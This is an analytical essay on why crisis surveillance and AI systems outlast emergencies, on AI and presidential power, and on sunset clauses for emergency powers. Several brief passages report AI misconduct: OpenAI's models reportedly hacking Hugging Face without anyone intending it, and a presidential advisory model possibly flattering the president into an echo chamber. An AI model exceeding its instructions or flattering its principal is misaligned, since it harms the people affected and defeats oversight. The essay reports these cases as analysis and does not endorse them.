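The best statistical evidence that governments buy AI in response to unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) used news data to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and matched them with almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. In the quarter after unrest in their area, local authorities bought significantly more facial-recognition AI, along with more high-resolution cameras.

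Beraja and colleagues also tested whether the purchases reduced later unrest. Comparing areas directly would mislead, because officials buy more surveillance where they expect more trouble. The study therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. Weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest in areas with more facial recognition than in areas with less. This evidence is indirect, and the news data probably miss protests that censors hid, but the method deals with the most obvious problem with a direct comparison.

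They also found that companies that won a facial-recognition contract produced about 49 percent more software in the two years afterwards, for commercial customers as well as the government. Unrest can therefore help build an industry that still has products to sell after the unrest ends, which may help explain why such systems last. In a companion paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. Neither paper tracks whether a government later switched a system off, so they are better evidence about the surge during unrest than about how much of it remains afterwards.

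In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems across ten stages, from the original idea to each system's current state, using audits, procurement notices, news investigations and official statements. A security crisis had helped motivate three of the six.

- Flock Safety's cameras read car number plates in more than 6,000 American cities.
- British police forces use vans with live facial recognition.
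- Amsterdam built SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud.
- Israel's army used Lavender to recommend human targets in Gaza.
- China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines surveillance data about the people of Xinjiang.
- Moscow's metro introduced Sfera, a facial-recognition system, as a convenient way to pay fares.

Only Amsterdam formally dismantled its system, SlimmeCheck, after audits found bias. During testing, it had been more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens. Lavender is reportedly no longer in use, partly because of international pressure, but nobody has confirmed this. The other four systems were still gaining users or spreading to new places. Sfera was also put to a new use against protesters. By 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 Moscow residents over protests, and the police arrested some former protesters ahead of public holidays, before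 any protest had taken place.

Sania and colleagues chose systems that could serve authoritarian ends and had enough public documentation in English. These criteria favour large and controversial systems, so four out of six is not an estimate of how often AI systems persist. The researchers did not examine features that might prevent abuse, leaving those for later research.

In their cases, public bodies built the two systems that were stopped, SlimmeCheck and Lavender, whereas private companies supplied or helped develop the four that are expanding. If who built a system made no difference, there would be a 1 in 15 chance that the two stopped systems were the two built in-house. With so few cases and so many features to compare, the pattern could easily be chance. It could also arise because suppliers help to keep systems in use, or because an army or a city can stop its own software more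 quietly and with fewer contracts to end.

Sania and colleagues warn that scattered systems can be as hard to remove as centralized ones, because no single authority can switch them off. The recent history of Flock, a surveillance company, partly supports this. Chatellier (2026) reports in *Flock, l’entreprise de surveillance au cœur des controverses aux Etats-Unis* that the company now has a network of 120,000 cameras and that some customers ended their contracts in 2026 after cases of misuse. A town can leave the network without anyone's permission, but its residents still pass cameras in the next town.

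### Does software outlast the law?

In several of these cases, the software outlasted the legal power that first justified its use. England's compulsory notices expired in 2022, but the products and much of the data stayed. The Shin Bet lost permission to track patients but kept its phone-data system. France's authorisation lapsed in spring 2025, and the technology was still available when parliament passed a new one.

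The law still effectively limited use, because French and Israeli officials needed new authority before they could resume what they had been doing. But a government that already has the software can act on new authority almost at once, so it enters the next crisis more capable than before, even if every legal power has ended.

Software does not always outlast law. Hungary's freeze on mortgage rates has outlived many Covid-19 apps. A running service needs servers, updates and funding, so it tends to stop if neglected. Stored data cost little to keep and tend to remain. Nobody has counted enough systems and statutes to compare their survival rates, so the claim that software outlasts law is plausible for data but unproven for whole systems.

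One common explanation for why software stays in use is that officials who have spent millions on it may not want to admit that it has become unnecessary. Unlike the money already spent, the cost of building the same system again is a good reason to keep it. NHS England gave a reason of this kind when it said it was concerned about losing its capability, and that concern was reasonable for as long as hospitals needed the tools.

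Dependence on a supplier is the best-supported explanation for why crisis data systems are kept. Ministers could have ended Palantir's NHS contract in early 2027 but decided against it after a review found that switching suppliers within four months would be too disruptive, according to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, objects that the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after a termination. Hegarty writes for Foxglove, which campaigns to remove Palantir from the NHS.

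Hegarty's objection seriously weakens the four-month argument. If the contract had been terminated in early 2027, the 24 months of support that followed would have lasted until early 2029, about as long as the extension. The two paths could still differ in the meantime. Palantir says it will invest more in Britain over those two years, and more hospitals are due to join the platform, which could make the next supplier's job harder.

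The timetable also favours the existing supplier. Frith expects the new tender to take 18 months. At that pace, NHS England would have had to start looking in about September 2025 to have a replacement ready when the first three years ended in March 2027. That was only 18 months after the contract began and long before the planned rollout was complete. A break clause is much less useful without this preparation. Powell notes that NHS England and Palantir maintain that the contract contains safeguards against dependence on one supplier. The tender due to start in the second half of 2027 will be the first serious test of those safeguards.

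Merging datasets also makes crisis data harder to delete. Once an agency has joined Covid-19 records to hospital records and built waiting-list tools on the result, it can't delete the Covid-19 records without checking what else would stop working. Keeping the sources separate would make deletion easier but remove much of the benefit of combining them. The NHS platform partly avoids this problem because it connects existing datasets without copying all of them into one central database.

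The remaining reason these systems stay in use is that staff have been trained on them, and the evidence for this comes mainly from France. The police, the transport companies and the city of Cannes unanimously praised the AI cameras, even though the evaluation found that the software led to few interventions. They had spent time calibrating it and could expect it to improve. Their opinion deserves weight because they know the work, but they would also lose a tool if the trial ended. The people being filmed have no comparable role in the decision, and the evaluation committee received very few comments from the public.

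## How AI could weaken two old limits: emergencies end, and officials can refuse

Most of the crisis systems that governments kept needed little AI, and governments kept them for familiar reasons, such as finding a second use for them or depending on a supplier. The strongest argument that AI would change this pattern is in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, by the American law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025). Presidential power used to be limited because emergencies ended and because presidents depended on officials who could delay, leak or refuse their orders. Rozenshtein expects AI to weaken both limits.

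His argument about officials is stronger than his argument about emergencies ending. The United States already had dozens of open-ended emergencies before AI was involved, so that limit was already weak. Almost everything written about AI's effect on either limit is a forecast, though, and the few observed cases are small.

### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

Rozenshtein once worked as a lawyer in the Justice Department, and he thinks that practical difficulty has always limited presidents more than law has. One person can't supervise nearly 3 million employees. He describes five mechanisms through which AI could increase presidential power:

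- AI-enabled attacks could provide a continuing reason for emergency powers.
- Automated surveillance could let the government enforce every rule against everyone. Legislators set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor cases, so the result would be harsher than they intended.
- The government could flood the public with AI-written messages tailored to each reader.
- In national security, official secrecy would surround AI systems that even their designers can't fully explain.
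- A model trained on the president's preferences could apply them to decisions throughout the executive branch.

Rozenshtein expected AI to build large programs and produce advanced mathematical proofs by 2030. It already does both, so his technical assumptions have held up well, but his legal and political ones are more doubtful.

One of his own examples shows that a stronger executive branch doesn't always mean a stronger president. A military AI detects a foreign intrusion into the electricity grid at 3:47 a.m. and disrupts the attacker's military networks within three minutes. The president hears about it over breakfast. The executive branch has gained a formidable power, but the president had no part in using it.

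### An emergency that doesn't end

American courts usually defer to a president who claims an emergency. Rozenshtein argues that the constitutional system could cope with this because emergencies were rare and eventually ended. AI could create a danger that doesn't end, because foreign governments could use it to find weak points and launch automated attacks faster than defenders can respond.

In his main example, a foreign adversary uses AI to attack the power grid, the financial system or the water supply. Within hours the president invokes his constitutional authority and two statutes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him restrict economic dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, and the Defense Production Act lets him direct industry to meet defence needs. AI begins to monitor all network traffic, and algorithms screen financial transactions. The attack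 may be over in 48 hours, but nobody dismantles the monitoring, so it is ready for the next emergency.

The attack and the president's quick response are believable. The legal basis is weaker than it appears in the example, because a statute about foreign economic dealings gives little support for monitoring all network traffic inside the country. The president would have to rely on broad claims about his constitutional authority, which a court might reject.

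Rozenshtein offers no evidence for the most important step, that nobody switches the monitoring off, but the record of crisis data systems makes it plausible. Governments tended to keep systems that had another use, and police and tax investigators would have many uses for records of payments and network traffic. Like France's cameras, such monitoring also requires no daily effort from the people being monitored.

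But the example doesn't show an emergency becoming permanent. The technical residue could remain just as easily after an emergency that ended on time, so a strict time limit on emergencies would do little about the problem Rozenshtein describes.

His claim that emergencies used to end is the weakest part of the argument, because emergencies persisted and executive power grew without the help of AI. By his own count, the United States has more than 40 continuing national emergencies. Barack Obama declared one of them, over cyberattacks from abroad, in 2015, and his successors have kept renewing it. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many American emergency powers have become "near-blank checks" that the executive can use at will, in an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*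 dates the present era of growing executive power to the attacks of September 2001.

A narrower version of the claim still holds. In the past, legal emergencies often outlasted the danger, but critics could at least point out that the danger had faded. Posner and Vermeule doubted the ratchet mainly because a power becomes less useful once the threat has passed, so the legislature can take it back. If AI-enabled attacks kept coming, the threat would not pass, and their argument would no longer apply.

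A permanent danger also weakens the case for emergency powers, because their usual justification is that there is no time to legislate. After a year of attacks, Congress would have had time to write an ordinary law with its own limits. That law might still give the president lasting new powers, as France's 2017 law did for its executive, but Congress would have decided which ones.

It is also not certain that attackers will stay ahead. Rozenshtein himself mentions that the federal cybersecurity agency's automated systems block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year. If AI helps defenders as much as attackers, attacks may become a constant nuisance, like fraud, and a president would find it harder to call them an emergency.

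### Emergency powers before any emergency

An executive could also use emergency powers because of what AI might do. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), Kevin Frazier warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. An emergency based on that fear would have no obvious end, because the possibility that a future AI system will cause a disaster doesn't visibly recede the way a flood does.

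Governments could draw on existing public fear of AI. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity.

American lawmakers made several proposals for emergency powers over AI in 2026. In July, a bipartisan group in the House introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The sponsors could cite a recent incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it, as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports.

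In November, official recommendations in California included a power to order an immediate shutdown, and three members of Congress outlined a law that would let the government stop models posing a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a risk-management site, notes that summaries of the two proposals don't specify what evidence would justify a shutdown. Klaassen and Frazier also find it unclear who would decide, what would be shut down and when that would be justified.

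Frazier's warning is fair while the triggers stay this vague. But a shutdown power that nobody may use until the damage is done would help little against a fast-moving system, so some authority to act early seems reasonable. A shutdown power is also much narrower than a power to monitor everybody's network traffic. Passing such a law in advance is arguably how emergency legislation should work, provided the legislature defines the danger and makes each order expire.

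In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He conceded that the fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). The speech had no legal effect, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency. Sanders was asking Congress to pass his bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which has sat in a Senate committee since September. He plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). A legislature passing an ordinary law because it feels urgency is quite different from an executive claiming emergency powers.

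President Donald Trump could claim more emergency power because of AI, but he has shown little interest in controlling the technology. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) writes that "The AI emergency is upon us" and complains that his administration resists controls. Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI. This is some evidence that a frightening technology does not automatically lead presidents to claim more emergency power, and that much depends on whether they want to use it.

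Trump has found other ways to gain discretion over AI. His order of June 2026 invokes no statute, and companies take part voluntarily. The National Security Agency uses a classified procedure to decide which models the order covers. Developers of those models are expected to give the government 30 days' access before releasing them to "trusted partners", a term the order doesn't define. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that this arrangement could let the White House and a few companies control the market indefinitely, though it accepts that the order may have no effect. If the order does work that way, the executive will have gained lasting influence without relying on an emergency that could expire.

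Existing law may not support much more than this. President Joe Biden's earlier order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, and a paper from the Mercatus Center argues that parts of the order exceeded the Act. An article from the Civitas Institute argues that neither this Act nor related emergency provisions let a president vet AI models before release. It cites the Supreme Court's 1952 decision that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War, an example of a court rejecting a president's claim of necessity.

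Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. They want developers to test models for dangerous abilities and agree on safeguards beforehand. If such precautions worked, governments would have fewer occasions to use emergency powers.

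Commentators disagree about how exceptional the government's response should be. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues against extraordinary measures. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to treat advanced AI as a national security matter despite criticism, and wants security measures that distribute some of the power. His forecast seems more likely to be right than the hope that governments will stay out, since the proposals of 2026 already move in that direction.

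### The president's preferences in every office

Truman predicted in 1952 that Dwight Eisenhower, a general, would give orders as president and find that nothing happened. Career officials can work slowly, interpret an instruction narrowly, or not know what the president wants. Rozenshtein thinks a president can attend to perhaps 20 or 30 major issues and that officials decide the rest.

AI could let the president apply his views to every agency decision, including those he never reviews. Engineers would train a model, which Rozenshtein calls "TrumpGPT", on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. An official drafting a rule on wetlands would have to submit the draft to the model, which would compare it with the president's statements on energy. White House staff would sometimes show the president a sample of the model's decisions and correct the model where he disagreed.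 During an emergency, the same model could apply his priorities in every agency at once.

No government is known to have built such a system. The nearest case in the lecture is from early 2025, when the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) asked federal employees to accept new conditions or resign. Rozenshtein says that DOGE used Llama 2, an AI model from Meta, to review and classify their replies. DOGE later asked employees what they had done that week and used AI to judge whether their work was essential.

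Rozenshtein was more cautious in a later conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Relying on press reports, he said he did not know how far DOGE had got, and he described its work as largely a shambles. The episode shows that officials at the centre wanted to use AI to watch the workforce, but not that AI made the workforce obey.

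Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn what a president wants. After American forces struck a boat near Venezuela twice, Trump said he wouldn't have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have ordered it if he expected no trouble. Two specialists in presidential power couldn't settle what the president wanted, so there may be no stable preference for a model to learn.

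Rozenshtein replied that the model needs only to do better than the officials it replaces, and that it would help least with prominent decisions like this one. That is sensible, but it means the model could do less early in a crisis, when the important decisions are prominent and often new. It would be more useful months later, when the emergency involves thousands of routine decisions about permits, payments or asylum claims. If so, this kind of AI would do more to help the executive keep using its emergency powers than to expand them at the start.

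Under Goldsmith's questioning, Rozenshtein also accepted that AI might be only the next step after the telegraph, which let Abraham Lincoln direct generals from Washington. He said that even a 10 percent increase in a president's power would matter a great deal. This version of his argument is much easier to defend, but it implies that AI would continue the existing pattern rather than break it.

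### What officials do that software might not

In Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, Rozenshtein, Cullen O'Keefe, Christoph Winter and other legal scholars describe what a government would lose by replacing officials with AI. Officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders because they have consciences, the law protects them if they refuse, and a later president might prosecute them if they comply. Soldiers who hesitated in South Korea in 2024 helped defeat an attempt at martial law. Officials also leak, which is how the public learned about the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. An AI system would by default obey its operators and keep their secrets.

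AI could also act before a court has time to intervene. A judge can halt a deportation programme while officers are still working through the cases, but if software has already harmed people, they may have to sue for compensation, which is harder. It may also be difficult to prove that a government system was responsible for an act such as hacking a rival politician.

A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. If *n* officials handle an order and each has a chance *p* of refusing or exposing it, then

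chance that at least one does so = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of ten officials has a 10 percent chance of refusing an order, the chance that at least one refuses is about 65 percent. If software replaces seven of them, that chance falls to 27 percent. The formula overstates the chance of refusal because it assumes that officials decide independently, when people tend to follow their colleagues and a president can appoint loyal officials.

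Friction also blocks lawful policies. Suppose that each official has a 2 percent chance of obstructing a legal order because he dislikes it. Ten officials would then obstruct about 18 percent of such orders, and three about 6 percent. Goldsmith makes the democratic version of this point, that voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that reasonable people may differ on how far friction is a proper check on the executive. The answer probably differs by task, since delay in detaining people gives a lawyer time to reach a judge, but delay in paying flood victims protects nobody.

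The closest observed case of software making officials less likely to refuse is the misuse of health codes against bank customers in Zhengzhou, which needed no advanced AI. The abuse became public because the customers could see that their codes had turned red. A system that secretly put people on a watch list would be harder to expose.

The forecast also depends on AI being obedient. The Hugging Face hack casts doubt on that assumption, because OpenAI's models did something nobody had asked for. Rozenshtein again answers that AI needs only to follow the president's wishes more closely than people do. Unpredictability may well make a cautious president hesitate to rely on AI, but it is no substitute for an official's conscience, because a model that ignores its instructions is as likely to exceed an unlawful order as to refuse it.

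For now, slow adoption is the main protection. O'Keefe and colleagues say that advanced AI has not yet transformed the executive branch and that governments are slow and clumsy buyers of software. Goldsmith was very sceptical that the US government could build Rozenshtein's system within three to five years. Rozenshtein conceded this for the most ambitious version, but thought a narrow task such as scoring asylum applications would be easy. Rozenshtein also reported in his lecture that federal uses of generative AI rose ninefold in a year, though that figure doesn't show how many of them affect decisions.

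Slow adoption of AI is least reliable as a safeguard in an emergency. A government that would normally spend two years on a tender may buy a system in a week if people are dying. England's health service brought in Palantir for £1 in the first month of the pandemic, and the company was still working for it years later.

### Information flowing up to the president

*The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) agrees that AI could concentrate presidential power but argues that Rozenshtein has the direction wrong. DiNapoli, a lawyer in the US Army, expects the larger change to come from a single model in the Oval Office that gathers information from the whole government and advises the president. Separate AI agents might cover defence, diplomacy and finance, or legal analysis and briefings, each drawing on its own data. Had such a model existed during the Cuban missile crisis, John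 F. Kennedy could have consulted it when the CIA vastly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba.

This seems more achievable than TrumpGPT because only one office has to adopt it. It would also give officials less influence over what the president asks them to do. Research on the Gulf War found that bureaucratic politics matters most when officials draw up the options, and a president with his own model could draw up options without them. He would still need people to carry out his choice, so officials could still refuse.

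The agencies would still supply most of the data and could decide what to pass on. DiNapoli also warns that a model might flatter the president, creating an echo chamber. That would be especially dangerous in a crisis, when unwelcome facts from subordinates may be what a president most needs to hear.

Few existing rules would constrain the model. Most limits on AI in the US government come from executive orders and agency directives, and DiNapoli says the president need not follow these. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, would still limit what the model could collect about people in the United States. The president must perform some duties himself, such as deciding whether to approve a bill, but it is unclear whether he would breach them by always following a model's advice.

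The model could even make some oversight easier. The Presidential Records Act may require the White House to keep the president's questions and the model's answers, and Congress could require complete logs as a condition of funding the model. These records would reveal more about a decision than an unrecorded conversation with an adviser, unless the president kept them secret by claiming executive privilege.

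"Inevitable" is too strong a word for DiNapoli's forecast, which is based mainly on the spread of AI among federal employees and company executives. For example, he cites research by SAP in which 44 percent of executives said they would override a planned decision because of AI. SAP sells business software, and what executives say they would do is weak evidence of what a president will do in a war.

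### AI for judges, legislators and the people who refuse

Courts and legislatures can use AI too. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government systems could send automatic reports to congressional committees, and whether AI could help members negotiate and draft a bill quickly enough to stop an abuse. They also ask whether judges with expert AI tools would still have a reason to defer to the executive. That could matter a lot in emergencies, because judges often defer on the ground that the executive knows more.

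These are all proposals, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect the executive to benefit more from AI unless policy prevents it. The executive has more tasks to automate and one person in charge, while members of Congress must agree before Congress can act. AI could make up for a legislature's lack of time or expertise, but faster drafting won't help Congress check a president whom the majority supports. Hungary's parliament let Orbán rule by decree because his party controlled it.

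Developers could also build models that refuse unlawful orders, although nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Because copies of a model will mostly give the same answer, whoever controls the model can remove every refusal with a single change, whereas a president who replaces one official still has to deal with the others, who each make their own judgement.

Governments have reason to seek that control. O'Keefe and colleagues list attempts by the US government to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards against government misuse. A company that runs its own model can refuse, though refusing has consequences. Once it has published the model for anyone to download, it can no longer refuse, so Meta could not have stopped DOGE from using Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies.

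## What expiry dates have achieved

A sunset clause can end an emergency power without any official having to refuse an order, but somebody usually renews the power before it expires. Legislatures in the United States, Britain, Australia and El Salvador have renewed crisis and counterterrorism powers many times, and several of the powers that lapsed were ones the authorities by then had little use for. In the United States, expiry dates have more often led legislators to narrow a power than to end it. All of this evidence is about laws, and none of it involves AI.

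### What a sunset clause can require

Sunset clauses run from a month in El Salvador's constitution to ten years in some Australian counterterrorism laws. They also vary in who may renew the power. A legislature often votes on renewal, but the American president, who uses the emergency powers, can renew a national emergency alone each year.

In Britain, a minister often drafts the extension and Parliament approves it, sometimes with very little attention. *Valerie Chairs Second Delegated Legislation Committee* (Vaz, 2026) describes regulations that a parliamentary committee considered in April 2026. They extended by six months a power from the 2022 energy crisis that lets ministers help with energy costs. The government wanted to use it to pay 75 percent of what a renewable-energy scheme costs domestic suppliers. The example is fairly harmless, but the power gained a new use as well as more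 time.

Most renewals need only a simple majority, which a governing party normally has. In South Africa, 60 percent of the National Assembly must approve every extension of a state of emergency after the first. *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), by the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, proposes a threshold that rises over time from 60 to 70 and then 80 percent. This would protect the opposition, but at the 80 percent stage little more than a fifth of the legislature could end powers that a real danger still justified.

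An expiry clause can require the government to report how it has used a power before legislators vote on renewing it, or it can let ministers ask for more time without giving evidence. It also matters whether legislators can change the power when they renew it. British MPs usually have to accept or reject a renewal as a whole, while members of Congress can add conditions because they renew a power by passing a new law.

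### How often a power survives

The number of votes matters as much as the odds in each one. If a power needs *n* renewals and each has a chance *r* of passing, then

chance that the power survives = *r*^*n*

The same formula works for a power with no expiry date if *r* is the chance of getting through a year without repeal and *n* is the number of years. With some invented rates, the chances of lasting ten years are:

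| Rule | Calculation | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry date, 5 percent chance of repeal each year | 0.95^10 | 60 percent |
| Vote every year, 90 percent chance of renewal | 0.90^10 | 35 percent |
| Vote every five years, 95 percent chance of renewal | 0.95^2 | 90 percent |

A sunset clause with rare, easy renewals can therefore be weaker than no sunset clause. At these rates, a renewal vote held every five years must fail at least 23 percent of the time to limit the power more than the yearly chance of repeal does.

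The calculation leaves out any attempt to repeal the power between the votes held every five years. If there were still a 5 percent chance of repeal each year as well, the power would have a 54 percent chance of lasting ten years, slightly less than with no expiry date. So the expiry date does harm only if it replaces other attempts at repeal. That could easily happen, because ministers can tell critics to wait for the next renewal vote, and reformers may save their effort for it.

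The formula also treats every vote as independent. But the same legislators vote in January and February, so twelve votes a year may be worth little more than one. An extra vote adds most when something has changed since the last one, such as the majority, the danger or what the public knows.

### Monthly votes in El Salvador

El Salvador's Legislative Assembly approved a state of emergency on 27 March 2022, during a wave of gang killings. The constitution limits such an emergency to 30 days but allows extensions while the circumstances that caused it continue. In November 2026 the assembly approved the 57th extension, which runs to 27 December, according to Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026).

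If each vote independently had a 90 percent chance of passing, the chance of 57 renewals in a row would be about 1 in 400. For such a run to have even a 50 percent chance, each vote would need a nearly 99 percent chance of passing. The votes were probably never in much doubt, because President Nayib Bukele's party dominates the assembly. Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea concede prórroga 56 del régimen de excepción* (2026) reports that the October extension passed with 57 votes. The assembly has 60 members, so 95 percent voted in favor, and even Ackerman's highest threshold would not have stopped the extension.

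The authorities had made more than 93,000 arrests under the emergency by September 2026, according to La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026). Officials justify extending the emergency on safety grounds. News Millenium's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026) credits it with 1,212 days without a homicide, in a country that had 106.3 murders per 100,000 people in 2015.

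The fall in killings helps to explain why the emergency is popular, but it also weakens the legal argument for extending it. If the country is now as safe as the government says, the circumstances of March 2022 have largely gone. The government can reply that the gangs would return without the emergency. The monthly votes cannot test this claim, because the assembly has never let the emergency lapse.

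### Three American powers after 9/11

Three American powers that grew out of the response to the 11 September 2001 attacks have had very different expiry rules. The first, the authorisation for military force that Congress passed that month, has no expiry date. Congress had refused to authorise force against terrorism in general, but later presidents interpreted the law to cover "associated forces" and used it against Islamic State and the Somali group al-Shabaab, neither of which existed under that name in 2001.

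The authorization is still in force 25 years later, and no president has needed a renewal vote to keep using it this way. Congress can repeal such laws even if they have no expiry date. In December 2025 it repealed its authorizations for the two wars against Iraq, but by then the more recent one was 23 years old.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government obtain a court order for "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. Before 2001, investigators could use this procedure only for the records of four kinds of business, such as vehicle rental companies. Congress set section 215 to expire at the end of 2005. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight extensions, which lasted from about five weeks to four and a half years.

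In 2006 the government began to use section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress extended the power four times between 2009 and 2011 without a public debate about this, its most important use. The public learned of the bulk collection only in 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. At the next renewal, in 2015, Congress banned bulk collection and required each request to identify something specific, such as a person, an account or a device.

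The expiry date helped the reformers in 2015 because the government needed a new law to keep the power. Earlier expiry dates had not ended bulk collection. The difference in 2015 was the leak, so a renewal vote seems much more useful when legislators and the public know how the government uses the power.

Section 215 lapsed for a day in 2015 and again on 15 March 2020. Both chambers passed versions of another renewal in 2020 but never agreed on a text. By then the power had lost some of its value. The National Security Agency (NSA) had deleted three years of phone records in 2018 because of errors, and it had suspended the programme by 2019.

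After the 2020 lapse, the law returned to its wording of October 2001. But some collection under section 215 could continue, because a grandfather clause keeps the expired law in force for investigations that began, and possible offences that took place, before the expiry date. An investigation of a long-established terrorist group could therefore rely on section 215 for years. Four years after the lapse, the Congressional Research Service (2024) still listed the provisions as expired.

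The third power is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Congress passed it in 2008, after a dispute over the Bush administration's warrantless wiretapping. It lets agencies make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. There were nearly 350,000 targets in 2025. The collected communications include targets' messages to and from Americans, and the FBI can search them for Americans' data without a warrant.

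Marquis (2025) notes in *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* that earlier renewal cycles for Section 702 had exceeded five years. In 2024 Congress renewed it for only two years and made 56 changes, by CyberScoop's count. One of them put into law the FBI's internal rules for approving searches. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

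Supporters and critics interpret these numbers differently. Much of the fall came before the 2024 law, so the new rules cannot have caused all of it. The approaching renewal may have helped lower the numbers before then, because the FBI knew it would have to defend its record to Congress.

### How Section 702 lapsed

In April 2026 the House of Representatives passed a three-year extension of Section 702 by 235 votes to 191, after Republican rebels had defeated five-year and 18-month versions (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). The Senate did not take it up. Congress had already extended Section 702 by ten days that month, and instead gave it another 45 days (The Washington Times, 2026). The main dispute was whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' data.

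A compromise seemed possible until President Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte was a housing official known for using his position to attack people the president saw as enemies. Democrats feared that he would misuse surveillance data and refused to renew Section 702 while he was Trump's pick, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Section 702 expired on 12 June for the first time since Congress created it.

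Section 702's expiry date let the Democratic opposition withhold a power from officials it did not trust, although Congress had not decided that the agencies no longer needed that power. This is a reasonable use of a sunset clause. Without the date, Democrats would have needed to pass a repeal through two chambers that Republicans controlled.

The lapse did not stop the collection, because the law's transition clause keeps existing orders in force until they expire. A special court approves the programme's rules each year, and its approval of 17 March 2026 lasts a year. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) notes that companies that refuse to comply face fines of at least $250,000 a day. During a similar gap in 2008, Yahoo refused to hand over data, and the court ordered it to comply.

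The Brennan Center campaigns for a warrant requirement, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) interprets the transition clause the same way. After the court's approval expires, the government will generally need an order for each target whose communications it collects inside the United States. To get one, it will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Doing this for anything like 350,000 targets would be a huge task.

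Other surveillance would continue even then. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that most of the NSA's overseas collection comes under a presidential order, Executive Order 12333, which the lapse does not affect. Shortly before the lapse, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft, if necessary, another executive order to fill the gap. Such an order might well fail in court, but if a president could replace an expired statute with his own order, the expiry date would achieve very little.

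The transition clause delays the effect of the lapse by about nine months, but it may also make legislators more willing to let a power lapse. Supporters of renewal had warned that surveillance would "go dark" on 12 June. Because the clause allowed surveillance to continue, members who wanted a warrant requirement could hold out with less fear of being blamed for an attack.

As of early December 2026, Section 702 is still expired, but collection continues under the March approval. Senior intelligence and justice officials asked Congress in November to restore the law. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. In mid-November, it was still undecided whether the bill would include the renewal.

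The timing of the renewal matters because Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. Jim Himes, a leading Democratic supporter of Section 702, expects a renewal next year would produce "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he has never felt so close to real reform.

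| Power | Expiry rule | Did Congress narrow it? | What continued after it lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 authorization for force | None | No | It has not lapsed |
| Section 215 | Eight extensions, expired in March 2020 | Yes, most clearly in 2015 | Use in older cases; the narrower law from before 2001 |
| Section 702 | Long and short extensions, expired in June 2026 | Yes, in 2024 | Collection until 17 March 2027 |

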